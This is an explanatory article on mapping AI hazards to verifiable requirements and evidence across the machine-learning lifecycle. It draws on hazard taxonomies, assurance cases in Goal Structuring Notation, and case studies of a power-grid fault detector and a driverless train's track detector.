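# Mapping AI hazards to verification requirements and evidence across the lifecycle

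## What does it mean to trace an AI hazard to evidence?

Hazard-to-evidence mapping is a safety engineering method for products that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers list what can go wrong with an AI component, such as bad training data or weather it cannot handle. For each problem, they record when in the component's life it can enter, what requirement would control it, how they checked that requirement, and what they found. These records support an argument that the whole product is safe enough to operate. The method draws on older practice for railways, cars and industrial machinery, which researchers have adapted to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples.

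A driverless train of the kind studied in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) has a track detector that labels every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. This helps the train judge whether an obstacle lies in its path. The detector learned from images in which people had labelled the track. If some of them labelled only the metal rails while others labelled the whole track structure, the detector learns an inconsistent boundary. On some stretch of line, it may then put the track in the wrong place, so that the train fails to stop for a car standing on the track.

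To prevent this, the developers write a labelling guideline. They require that an inspector check a set share of the labels against it, and that very few of those labels turn out wrong. The inspector reports the results. If the labels pass, the report supports a claim that they are good enough to learn from. Together with claims about fog, dirty lenses and so on, that claim supports the broader claim that the track detector is reliable enough. This in turn supports the claim that matters to passengers and people near the line, that the train will stop for obstacles.

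Each link in this chain has a name. The 2% in the table is an invented figure.

| Term | Meaning | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| System hazard | A potential source of harm at the level of the whole product | The train fails to stop for an obstacle |
| AI hazard | An AI-specific root cause that can lead to a system hazard | Wrong labels in the training images |
| Lifecycle stage | One phase in the life of an AI system, such as scoping, data preparation, modelling, deployment or monitoring | Data preparation |
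| Verifiable requirement | A statement about the data, model, process or system that evidence can show to be met or not met | "At most 2% of the reviewed labels are wrong" |
| Acceptance threshold | The value a metric must reach for the requirement to count as met | 2% |
| Measure | A metric that quantifies an AI hazard, or an action that reduces it | The label audit; the correction of bad labels |
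| Evidence | A recorded result, such as a test report, review or log, offered in support of a claim | The audit report |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system meets a claim; a safety case when the claim is safety | The argument that leads from the audit report, and much else, to the safety of the train |

The mapping itself is usually a large table of such chains, with a row for each combination of AI hazard, stage, requirement and measure.

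Measures and evidence are easy to confuse. The audit is a measure, and the report it produces is the evidence. If the audit finds too many errors, or the team keeps no usable record of it, the claim about the labels has no support. Correcting the bad labels is also a measure, but it provides no evidence of accuracy until someone checks the labels again.

Verification checks whether a thing meets its stated requirement, while validation checks whether the requirement, and the product that meets it, serve the intended purpose. Suppose a labeling guideline tells annotators to mark only the metal rails, and every label follows it. The labels pass verification, but the guideline could still be wrong for a train that has to detect a car whose bumper hangs over the edge of the track bed. Checking the labels against the guideline wouldn't reveal that error, so someone has to compare the guideline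 with what the train needs.

### System hazards and AI hazards

The official definition of "hazard" fits the train better than the labels. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that engineers usually cite as Guide 51, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. A safe train therefore still has hazards, which is why the claims in the example contain the word "enough".

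Individual industries narrow the definition of a hazard. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), covers only hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction.

A wrong label does not clearly fit either definition. The label itself injures nobody, and a detector trained on wrong labels does not malfunction in the ordinary sense, since it reproduces what it learned. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI hazard" for this kind of underlying cause, one that keeps a system from performing its intended function. The term is not limited to safety. Biased data can also be an AI hazard in a program that screens job applications, because a program that disadvantages applicants for their gender fails in its intended function.

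Terminology varies between papers, and sometimes within one. The 2024 train study calls the same root causes "AI safety concerns". The 2023 paper describes AI hazards as underlying causes and, a sentence later, as potential sources of harm. Guide 51 uses the latter phrase for the other end of the causal chain. The 2023 paper also warns that the field has no common interpretation of these terms yet.

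The distinction between system hazards and AI hazards matters because one system hazard usually has several possible AI hazards behind it. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The cause may be biased training data, with the bias introduced during data collection or preparation. It may also be the model's design, such as the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or the metric developers use to judge performance. Testing the finished detector can reveal the difference between the two groups of pedestrians, but not which of these causes the developers need to fix.

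### Assurance cases and Goal Structuring Notation

An assurance case explains why a set of checks is sufficient, which a table of checks does not. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, divide it into top-level claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them in steps. Each step holds only under certain assumptions. In their example, an infrared camera detects workers near a machine. The claim that it detects them assumes that their body heat remains visible through clothing, so the site may need to restrict what they wear. An engineer who doesn't write down this assumption could overlook the need for that restriction.

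Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British club of safety practitioners, sets out the rules. A goal is a claim, a strategy describes how a claim follows from the claims beneath it, a context fixes the scope in which a claim holds, and a solution is a reference to an item of evidence. A fragment for the train might read as follows, from the top down:

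- Goal 1 (a rectangle): "The track detector is reliable enough within its operational design domain."
- Context, attached to goal 1 (a rounded box): "Specification of the operational design domain."
- Strategy, under goal 1 (a parallelogram): "Argument over every AI hazard relevant to the track detector."
- Goal 2, under the strategy: "The training labels are accurate enough."
- Solution, under goal 2 (a circle): "Label audit report."

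The operational design domain (ODD) is the specified set of conditions in which the system has to work, such as a particular line, a range of speeds and certain kinds of weather. The fragment needs the second goal because GSN does not allow evidence to support a strategy directly.

The fragment is a bad argument as it stands. Placing goals under a parent goal in GSN asserts that together they are enough to establish it, but accurate labels alone cannot make a detector reliable. The argument also needs a goal for every other relevant AI hazard. Even then, the strategy depends on the team having found all of them. In GSN, an oval marks such an assumption, which SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated" statement.

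A critical reader might start with that oval, or might find in the audit report that the inspector reviewed only images from dry summer days. That would be a reason to doubt the labels on images with snow. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater, whether the doubt concerns a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The notation does not automatically guard against defeaters. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument but does not establish its truth.

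### Why conventional software assurance falls short

Engineers assured safety-critical software long before machine learning, and much of that practice depends on specifications. Under ISO 26262, developers refine safety requirements into increasingly detailed ones and verify each refinement against the level above. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that this assumes the requirements are complete. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, which is a large part of why developers turned to learning from examples.

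The training images cannot replace the missing specification, because they cover only a finite number of cases and a specification must apply to every possible input. Successful training also does not verify the model, because training fits the model to those same cases.

Conventional standards also prescribe development measures. Many assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to the risk, and list suitable measures for each level in tables. Adler and Klaes see two obstacles to adding such tables for AI. First, the standards never state how effective the existing software measures are, so there is no basis for choosing AI measures of equal strength. Second, learned classifiers fail far more often than the highest level, SIL 4, allows. Its target is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 failures per demand, whereas Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned classifiers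 on common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The comparison is loose, since the standards apply those targets to random hardware faults and treat all software faults as systematic. Still, it suggests that a table of good practices would not be enough to get a classifier to SIL 4. Adler and Klaes conclude that developers should argue case by case that their chosen measures suffice.

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, give the underlying difficulty a name, the semantic gap. It is the difference between what people intend a system to do, much of it implicit, and what they manage to put into an explicit specification. They trace it to three causes, which they illustrate with automated driving in cities:

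- The environment is open. Streets hold road users of many shapes and speeds, and the mix changes as new vehicles appear and people adapt to automated cars.
- The system is itself complex, with several kinds of sensor and with algorithms that predict what others will do.
- Decisions pass from people to the system. Without a driver in reserve, the specification has to cover every situation, including those in which no completely safe option exists.

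Burton and colleagues think machine learning only moves the specification problem, even though a model can learn what nobody can specify. Instead of writing down the intended behaviour, developers have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an unwritten intention. A model might, for example, give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, with 67% for a road sign, although a person can see no real difference between the frames. Developers can narrow the gap between intended and learned behaviour by restricting the task, say to certain stretches of highway in good weather with no overtaking, but the product then does less.

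Definitions of the semantic gap also differ. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as the gap between implied and realized functionality, which includes shortcomings in the finished system as well as holes in the specification. These two are harder to separate in a learned system than in conventional software, because the labels partly serve as the specification. For example, an annotator who marks only the rails has in effect specified the wrong thing.

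*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that verification has to extend to the data. Engineers normally state their assumptions and then verify that the system works under them. In a learned system, many of the assumptions are unstated and embedded in the training data, while the test data contains assumptions about where the system may operate. Evidence about the data, such as a label audit, therefore belongs in a safety argument.

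The car industry now treats failures of this kind separately from breakdowns. Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning an incomplete specification or a component that does not perform well enough. Engineers call this subject SOTIF. A loose camera cable is a functional safety problem. If the cable, camera and computer all work but the detector still misses a pedestrian in fog, the failure falls under SOTIF.

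ISO names machine learning as a case where such insufficiencies are relevant, and most AI hazards, including wrong labels, fall under SOTIF. A car needs both SOTIF and functional safety. In 2019 Burton and colleagues objected that the SOTIF work concentrated on driver assistance, but the 2022 edition covers all levels of driving automation, and ISO/PAS 8800 has since added guidance specific to AI in road vehicles.

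### Who uses the mapping

Developers mostly want to know what they have to do now. If they are preparing data, they can filter the table for that stage and find the labelling requirements before training. An error caught there does not spread into later stages, and it probably takes less work to fix. Developers can also use the table to see which problems they share with others. In the 2023 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues make the AI developer chiefly responsible for hazards inside the AI software, whereas addressing a poor description of the operating environment also requires domain experts.

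A safety engineer can use the table to look for AI hazards that no measure addresses. The engineer also has to judge what a component's score means for the whole train, which is harder. A detector may pass every numerical threshold and still be inadequate. In the train study, Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds can create false confidence. They want safety, AI and domain specialists to evaluate the evidence together and document why they consider it adequate.

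The assessor, a person or body independent of the developers, judges whether the assurance case holds, and tends to read the chain in the opposite direction, from the safety claim down to the report. According to Adler and Klaes, when there is no explicit argument, assessors can check every document that a standard demands, but the reason those documents show that a system is safe stays implicit in the standard, and it may no longer apply if the drafters had simpler machines in mind. An explicit argument lets an assessor challenge a particular step or ask for a particular record. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that work on AI hazards alone does not estimate the system's probability of causing harm, so an assessor who wants that estimate needs other evidence as well.

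## Which hazards arise at which stage of an AI system's life?

A hazard-to-evidence mapping covers only the AI hazards entered in it. For other kinds of product, engineers often start from a ready-made list. Preliminary hazard analysis, an established safety technique, begins with the significant hazards of a design, and the EU's machinery directive lists the hazards for that whole sector in an annex. Schnitzer and colleagues set out in 2023 to provide such a list for AI. It has 24 hazards, each with the lifecycle stages at which it can occur.

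### From nine concerns to forty risk sources

An earlier list came from engineers at Bosch. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, described nine "safety concerns" about deep neural networks, the many-layered models that automated cars use to recognise objects:

- The development data is a poor approximation of the real world.
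- The world changes after training.
- People cannot follow how the network reaches its outputs.
- Nobody knows how it behaves in rare critical situations.
- Its confidence scores are unreliable.
- Small changes to the input can change the output (brittleness).
- The test data is too similar to the training data.
- Poor labels distort both training and testing.
- The usual metrics ignore safety.

Their example for the last concern is an emergency brake in a car driving at 30 km/h. Failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away hardly matters, but common metrics count that miss the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

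*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) revised the Bosch list to fourteen concerns. Six stayed the same and two became broader. The concern about unrepresentative data was split into four: nobody can fully specify the operational design domain (ODD), no dataset can cover it, data contains biases, and development data may come from a different source than field data, such as another camera. One new concern covers side effects of choices made while building the model, a process the 2020 list treated as a black box. The other covers mismatches between what people intend, what they specify and what the network learns.

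The revision also explains why a concern need not cause harm. Suppose a car's network was never trained on a certain kind of stop sign. This weakness has no effect until the car meets such a sign. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on, but if it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the car stops anyway.

Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns by source: the open world, the data, the network, and analysis and evaluation. This helps a company assign each concern to a team, but gives little information about when each one arises. For example, the open-world category includes both limits on specifying the ODD, which affect a project from its first day, and changes in the world over time, which may take years to appear.

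Schnitzer and colleagues' list of 24 AI hazards is broader than the 2020 Bosch list, which they cite in eight entries. They drew on work about healthcare, ethics and security as well as driving, and added privacy, attacks on training data, and project decisions such as how much to automate.

The most recent extension, *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), looks for the hazards implicit in the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research went through 87 requirements and named the risk source behind each one that seemed specific to AI. Two researchers then merged the resulting 107 labels into 40 risk sources. Thirteen of these concern people working with AI, including automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output), unskilled overseers and the lack of a way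 to stop the system. The 2023 list touches on such problems only in its entries on transparency and automation.

The 2026 list is larger than the older one, but it has no explicit entry for changes in data over time, and it sorts risk sources by article of law rather than by lifecycle stage. The four raters worked at the same institution. They agreed least on which requirements concern AI-specific risks, with agreement of 0.61 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

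### The 24 hazards by stage

The 2023 taxonomy classifies each hazard along three axes. The lifecycle stage indicates when to deal with it. The mode indicates how:

- Technical hazards are deficiencies that a team can measure and reduce with quantitative methods. Overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data, shows up as a gap between performance on training data and on validation data.
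- Socio-technical hazards also have metrics, but people have to judge which metric captures something like fairness or privacy.
- Procedural hazards are mistakes in how people work. No number captures a poor choice of model, so the developer might write down the reasons for the choice and a second person might review them.

The level indicates where to act. The "system" is the AI software, and the "application" also includes the hardware and the operating environment.

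In the table, stage 1 is scoping, 2 is data collection and preparation, 3 is modelling, 4 is evaluation and deployment, and 5 is monitoring and maintenance.

| AI hazard | Stages | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Inappropriate degree of automation | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Inadequate planning of performance requirements | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Procedural | System |
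| Insufficient development documentation | 1, 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
| Inappropriate degree of transparency to end users | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Missing requirements for the hardware | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Poor model design choices | 1, 3 | Procedural | System |
| Untrustworthy data source | 2 | Procedural | System |
| Lack of data understanding | 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
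| Discriminative data bias | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
| Harm to users' data privacy | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
| Incorrect data labels | 2 | Technical | System |
| Data poisoning | 2 | Technical | System |
| Insufficient data representation | 2 | Technical | System |
| Problems of synthetic data | 2 | Technical | System |
| Inappropriate data splitting | 2 | Procedural | System |
| Over- and underfitting | 3 | Technical | System |
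| Lack of explainability | 3 | Socio-technical | System |
| Unreliability in corner cases | 3 | Technical | System |
| Lack of robustness | 3 | Technical | System |
| Uncertainty concerns | 3 | Technical | System |
| Operational data issues | 4 | Technical | Application |
| Data drift | 5 | Technical | System |
| Concept drift | 5 | Technical | System |

Counting each hazard once for every stage in which it arises gives 40 assignments: 7 in scoping, 11 in data collection and preparation, 9 in modelling, 6 in evaluation and deployment, and 7 in monitoring and maintenance. The eight hazards that span several stages are all procedural. This makes sense because a poor decision stays in force until someone revisits it. Five of the seven hazards in the monitoring stage are already present in scoping, and only the two kinds of drift are new.

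During scoping, specifying the operational design domain (ODD) probably matters most. Without it, a team cannot check whether its data covers the right conditions or recognise an input from outside them. Performance requirements can also go wrong at this stage if the metric does not reflect the system's purpose or the target later proves unreachable.

The data stage has the most entries. Insufficient data representation is one of the hardest to avoid because the training data should both match operating conditions and include enough rare cases, and these aims conflict. Willers and colleagues point out that test results carry over to the field only if the test data and the field data come from the same distribution, so adding rare accidents to the test set distorts the estimate of average performance. Engineers can put rare cases in a separate test set, but they then have to guess which situations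 are unusual for the network, and these may look ordinary to a person.

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts malicious examples into the training set. Inappropriate data splitting is usually accidental and can happen with video. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the model's score will be too high. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, each city appears in only one of the sets, which reduces this risk.

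Among the modelling hazards, lack of robustness means that small input changes cause large output changes. Corner cases are rare or ambiguous inputs. "Uncertainty concerns" refers to models that give no confidence estimates for their outputs, or give inaccurate ones. Willers and colleagues note that common networks tend to be overconfident, and that some can produce arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from their training data. Lack of explainability makes other hazards harder to find, since developers cannot see what the model relies on.

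Operational data issues arise when the data in the field differs unexpectedly from the test set. In that case the mismatch exists from the first day of operation, whereas drift develops over time. Let x stand for the input and y for the correct output:

- Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), away from the training data. Electric scooters are an example from Abrecht and colleagues. When they first appeared on the streets, many detection datasets contained none, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian.
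- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, p(y | x). Suppose a model looks for electrical faults in a power grid, and the operator installs equipment that produces the same current pattern as a fault. A signal that used to mean danger is now often harmless.

Concept drift is a change in which answers are correct for given inputs. Schnitzer and colleagues describe it as a change in the relationship between the input and the model's output, which is slightly off because a model that nobody retrains keeps giving the same answers to the same inputs. A team can detect data drift by comparing new inputs with old ones, but concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged, so finding it takes fresh information about the correct answers.

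### How the choice of lifecycle model moves a hazard

Other authors divide the lifecycle differently from the five stages used here. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) uses four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. It has no scoping stage because it treats requirements as an input to the process, and it includes monitoring in deployment. Verification is a separate stage because it produces the evidence that a model meets its requirements. Schnitzer and colleagues merge evaluation with deployment, arguing that AI developers evaluate their models continuously.

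The international standard for AI lifecycles is ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). It doesn't prescribe a particular lifecycle, but its example runs from inception to retirement and includes a continuous validation stage for detecting drift and technical malfunctions. Neither the standard nor the four-stage model classifies the 24 hazards, so the last two columns below are inferred from how each describes its stages.

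| AI hazard | Five-stage model | Four-stage model | Standard's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | Scoping and three later stages | None; it is part of the input | Inception |
| Incorrect data labels | Data collection and preparation | Data management | Design and development |
| Operational data issues | Evaluation and deployment | Model deployment | Verification and validation, or deployment |
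| Data drift | Monitoring and maintenance | Model deployment | Continuous validation |

The first row has the most serious consequences. A team that adopts the four-stage model and filters its hazards by stage may miss a badly specified ODD, because the specification was finished before the first stage began. The five-stage model stops at maintenance, so it has no obvious place for retirement hazards, such as personal data left in a discarded model.

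Lifecycle models with fewer stages locate hazards less precisely. *Astra* (2026), a recent taxonomy of AI risks, divides their origins into development, deployment and usage. Gaps in a dataset and mistakes in training both count as development, so that category gives an engineer little guidance on what to check next. Over-reliance and deliberate misuse, however, fit clearly under usage.

ISO/IEC notes that teams may repeat stages, return to earlier ones or work on several at once, and that different organisations may own different parts of the lifecycle. For instance, a company that buys its training data depends on another company's data preparation. ISO/IEC warns that the conditions for accepting a dataset are very difficult to formalise, so incorrect labels could enter at a stage the buyer never sees.

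### Where a hazard enters, where it shows and where to treat it

The 2023 taxonomy labels its lifecycle axis "When to address AI hazards", but the description also covers when hazards emerge, so a stage number can refer to either. The two stages largely coincide for incorrect labels, but they can be far apart for a detector that works better on some pedestrians than on others.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports tests of eight pedestrian detectors, all of which missed children more often than adults. The average difference in miss rate (the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find) was 20.14%. Children tend to appear smaller in images, and so do the pedestrians that detectors miss.

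If a pedestrian detector misses children more often than adults, the cause may lie in the data or the model, as with the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians. The training images may include too few children, or the network may handle small objects poorly. The problem may also date from scoping, if the team chose a camera without considering how small a child looks from a distance.

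Some of these causes can be detected before training starts. If the dataset records people's ages, for example, someone can count the children in it. The difference in miss rates can be found only once there is a trained model, and only if the team calculates the rate for each group, because an overall average would hide it. After deployment the problem may become harder to find, because the detector does not record the children it misses.

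The right fix depends on why the detector misses more children than adults. Adding training images of children should help if there were too few, but may do little if the cause is that children appear smaller in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) describes a way to distinguish these causes by checking whether differences between groups persist among pedestrians of similar height in the image. Even if the difference disappeared in that comparison, the detector would still miss more children at any given distance, because they appear smaller than adults at the same distance.

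The 24-hazard list places discriminative data bias only in the data stage. A developer who filters the list for modelling will not see it, and has to recognise the same problem under "poor model design choices". The mapping could solve this with separate columns for the stage where a hazard enters, the earliest stage where someone can detect it, and the stage where treatment works best.

Policy documents may reflect the same confusion. MIT researchers used a language model to sort AI governance documents by six lifecycle stages and found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and operation, rather than at data collection. Harm becomes visible at those later stages, but they are late to start looking for many of the 24 hazards.

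### AI Hazard Management and the power-grid study

A list does not tell a team what to do with each entry. For that, Schnitzer and colleagues propose a process called AI Hazard Management, which runs alongside development and repeats at every stage:

1. The team identifies relevant hazards by filtering the list twice. It first keeps only the hazards of the current stage, and then domain experts and data scientists remove those that do not apply to the product. They have to justify each decision to keep or remove a hazard.
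2. The team assesses each remaining hazard. For technical and socio-technical hazards it chooses metrics and acceptance criteria, and for procedural ones a second person reviews the documented reasons for a decision.
3. The team treats any hazard whose impact is not tolerable, and then assesses it again.
4. Throughout, the team documents its actions, results and reasons.

The cycle ends when the product meets every criterion or the team concludes that it cannot. If it cannot, the process requires a warning to the developer and additional safeguards. Treating one hazard can worsen another. For example, training a model to withstand noisy inputs may lower its general accuracy, so the team has to recheck accuracy afterwards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard, describes a similar sequence of identifying hazards, evaluating and controlling the risks, and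 monitoring whether the controls work.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the process with a tool for power grids. When a live line touches something that conducts poorly, only a small current may leak into the ground. Such a high-impedance ground fault can start a wildfire, and even specialists find it hard to recognise. The tool uses a neural network to look for these faults in voltage and current measurements, and alerts a person, who decides what to do.

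The study covers four hazards:

- Discriminative data bias was easy to dismiss, since the data contains only electrical measurements.
- Lack of robustness was relevant because measurements are noisy. The plan was to test the model on simulated disturbances and retrain it if performance fell too far. The team considered deliberate attacks on the input extremely unlikely.
- Transparency mattered because an alert could lead someone to shut down part of the grid. The remedy was a dashboard showing the data behind each alert.
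- Data drift was relevant because grids differ in size and climate. The plan was to compare new data with the training data at regular intervals, and to retrain the model for new locations.

The researchers simulated this process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totalling four hours; nobody ran it during the tool's development. The interviews show that people who know a product can talk through the steps and reach plausible decisions. The researchers conclude that the study "showed the framework's effectiveness", but it gives no thresholds, test results or measured improvement. The retraining step begins by assuming that the model has failed its robustness test. The study also has no comparison with a team working in its usual way, so it cannot show that the process finds hazards engineers would otherwise miss.

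The study dismisses discrimination because its data describes currents rather than people. That decision is open to challenge, because the study also acknowledges when discussing drift that the tool may work less well in some locations. If most of the training data came from cities, people in rural areas could be less protected from fires. The written justification is useful because it gives an assessor a specific claim to dispute.

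### Can a list of hazards be complete?

The power-grid study cannot resolve this either, because Schnitzer and colleagues compiled the list with that project's requirements in mind. They call it an initial list, say it mainly covers hazards of deep neural networks, and expect to extend it as they study more uses. In the later train study, Schnitzer and colleagues advise teams to add any new concern they uncover.

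Other hazard lists also come with warnings that they are incomplete. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes its ready-made hazards as "illustrative rather than comprehensive" and leaves assessors to add others that apply to their system. Schnitzer and colleagues call the 40 risk sources from the AI Act a minimum set, because the Act also requires providers to identify known and foreseeable risks that it does not name.

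The growth from 9 entries to 40 does not mean that the lists are nearly complete. Some of the growth comes from splitting entries, as when one Bosch concern became four. Some reflects a change of subject, and the newest list omits drift, which was on the oldest. The lists come from literature, expert judgement and legal text rather than from a systematic record of failures, so a hazard that researchers have not written about could be missing from all of them. Overlap between entries is a smaller problem because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, a measure aimed at the overlap addresses every concern that shares it.

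Even a complete list of headings would leave gaps under them. "Lack of robustness", for example, doesn't specify which disturbances the system must withstand. The train study names six kinds, including sensor noise, bad weather and dirt on the lens, but acknowledges that it is difficult to show that nothing is missing. It therefore adds a separate search for unknown conditions that make the detector fail. The next stage of the mapping addresses how a team turns such a search into a checkable requirement.

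Abrecht and colleagues give a different answer, based on the SOTIF standard, which deals with the limits of systems that work as designed. SOTIF requires engineers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, not to list every dangerous scenario. They must also keep monitoring the vehicles in operation to check their risk estimate. This is more realistic than demanding a complete list, but harder to support with evidence before release, when the developers have only their own data and tests.

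## How is a hazard turned into a requirement that can be checked?

Nobody can test a detector for "lack of robustness" until someone decides what it has to withstand and how well it has to cope. In the 2024 train study, Schnitzer and colleagues propose a method for making and recording such decisions, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns ("AI safety concern" is the study's term for an AI hazard). The study comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project that worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train from January 2022 to March 2025. The method has four elements:

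- a list of the AI hazards relevant to the product
- metrics and mitigation measures, with which the team quantifies and reduces each hazard
- a model of the AI lifecycle, which the team uses to schedule the measures
- verifiable requirements, which connect the hazards to the results of the measures

The verifiable requirements are the main addition to the earlier hazard lists. A hazard is abstract and a metric gives a number, but neither shows whether the number is good enough. A verifiable requirement is either met or not met.

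Many requirements set a threshold for a metric. Others are qualitative, because some hazards have no useful metric. For poor model design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that at least n independent experts review and approve the developers' reasons for their choices, with a larger n for a more critical product.

### The four steps

1. **Select.** AI specialists, safety engineers and domain experts start from a published list and remove the hazards that do not apply. For example, a product that uses only real images has no problem with synthetic data. They also add any hazards that the list lacks.
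2. **Decompose.** The team breaks each hazard into goals that suit the product. Fog and heavy rain matter to a regional train, but usually not to a vehicle inside a factory. The team stops when each goal is narrow enough for a metric or a review to provide meaningful evidence.
3. **Derive verifiable requirements.** The team writes down what would count as reaching each goal.
4. **Apply the measures.** The team checks each requirement at the planned lifecycle stage. If the result falls short, the team corrects the problem and checks again until the requirement is met.

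The study does not discuss a risk of the loop in the last step. If a team keeps adjusting a model and testing it on the same images, the model may end up working well only on those images, so repeated attempts need fresh test data.

Schnitzer and colleagues describe the aim as showing the "absence" of each hazard, but most thresholds allow some of the hazard to remain.

### The table and its readers

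The team records the results in its mapping table. The study gives ten rows for the track detector, simplified here. The team has to choose the thresholds x and ε.

| AI hazard | Stage | Verifiable requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Data | The labelling process follows quality guidelines | Labelling guidelines |
| Wrong labels | Data | The annotators have taken a test on the guidelines | Knowledge test |
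| Wrong labels | Data | Inspectors have reviewed more than x% of the labels | Sampled inspection |
| Wrong labels | Data | Label errors change performance by at most ε | Sensitivity analysis |
| Wrong labels | Data | Someone has revised or removed every image with a suspicious label | Confident learning |
| Synthetic data | Data | Performance on real and synthetic images differs by at most ε | Performance comparison |
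| Synthetic data | Data | Neuron activations on real and synthetic images differ by at most ε | Activation comparison |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Experts have approved the reasons for excluding attacks | Written argument |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | The model reaches a minimum score in every listed condition | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | The model reaches a minimum score on images from a search for unknown weaknesses | Counterfactual analysis |

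A data team that filters for its own stage sees seven of these rows, while the model training team sees three. The filter is slightly misleading because the sensitivity analysis and both comparisons with synthetic data need a trained model, so the data team cannot finish those rows before modelling starts. Here too, it would help to have separate columns for the stage where a hazard enters and the stage where someone can check it.

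The full table also has a column for the component, so an engineer responsible for the track detector can hide the rows about detecting people. Safety engineers can also look for gaps in the metrics themselves. In *safe.trAIn*, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report that they found very few metrics for explainability at the start of the project. They also checked for overlap, because several metrics that measure nearly the same thing add little coverage.

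An assessor can use the table to follow one hazard through all its requirements. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the project report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß from the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, recommends the table for detailed audits and a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for a quick overview. The columns that Schnitzer and colleagues suggest do not include the evidence, so an assessor would need at least a link from each row to the test report or review that settled it.

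### A score for the track detector

Driverless metros already run on closed lines, but a driverless regional train has to detect people and fallen trees on an open line. According to Meller and colleagues, the train uses the detected track to work out the space it will pass through, then checks that space for objects. If the track is detected incorrectly, the train may ignore an obstacle that another detector has correctly found.

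To score the track detector, developers compare the pixels it marks as track with a labelled version of the same image, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels marked as track in both versions) ÷ (pixels marked as track in at least one version)

The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the label and the detector's output have no track pixels in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label marks 1,000 pixels as track and the detector marks 900, of which 800 match the label. Together they mark 1,000 + 900 − 800 = 1,100 distinct pixels, so the IoU is 800 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.73. If the whole image has 100,000 pixels, the detector is right about 99.7% of them, but plain accuracy is a poor score for this task because most of those pixels are background.

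IoU can also give similar scores to detectors that pose different risks. Suppose another detector marks all 1,000 track pixels and 375 others. Its IoU is 1,000 ÷ 1,375, which is also about 0.73. The original detector misses a fifth of the track and could overlook an obstacle there, whereas this one is more likely to cause braking for a harmless object beside the track.

Recall, the share of true track pixels that a detector finds, is 80% for the original detector and 100% for the other, so it distinguishes the two. Schnitzer and colleagues reject recall and precision (the share of marked pixels that really are track) because they say developers would have to calculate them separately for each pixel. But developers can count pixels over a whole image, as in this example, so a team could set a minimum recall as well as a minimum IoU.

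In the formulas below, PI stands for "performance indicator", which for the track detector is the mean IoU over a set of images.

### Wrong labels

Earlier research suggests that neural networks can learn well despite random labelling errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the network may learn them as a pattern. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore try to eliminate systematic errors and control random ones. Their three goals are a sound labelling process, a check of the labels and their effect on the model, and automatic detection of bad labels.

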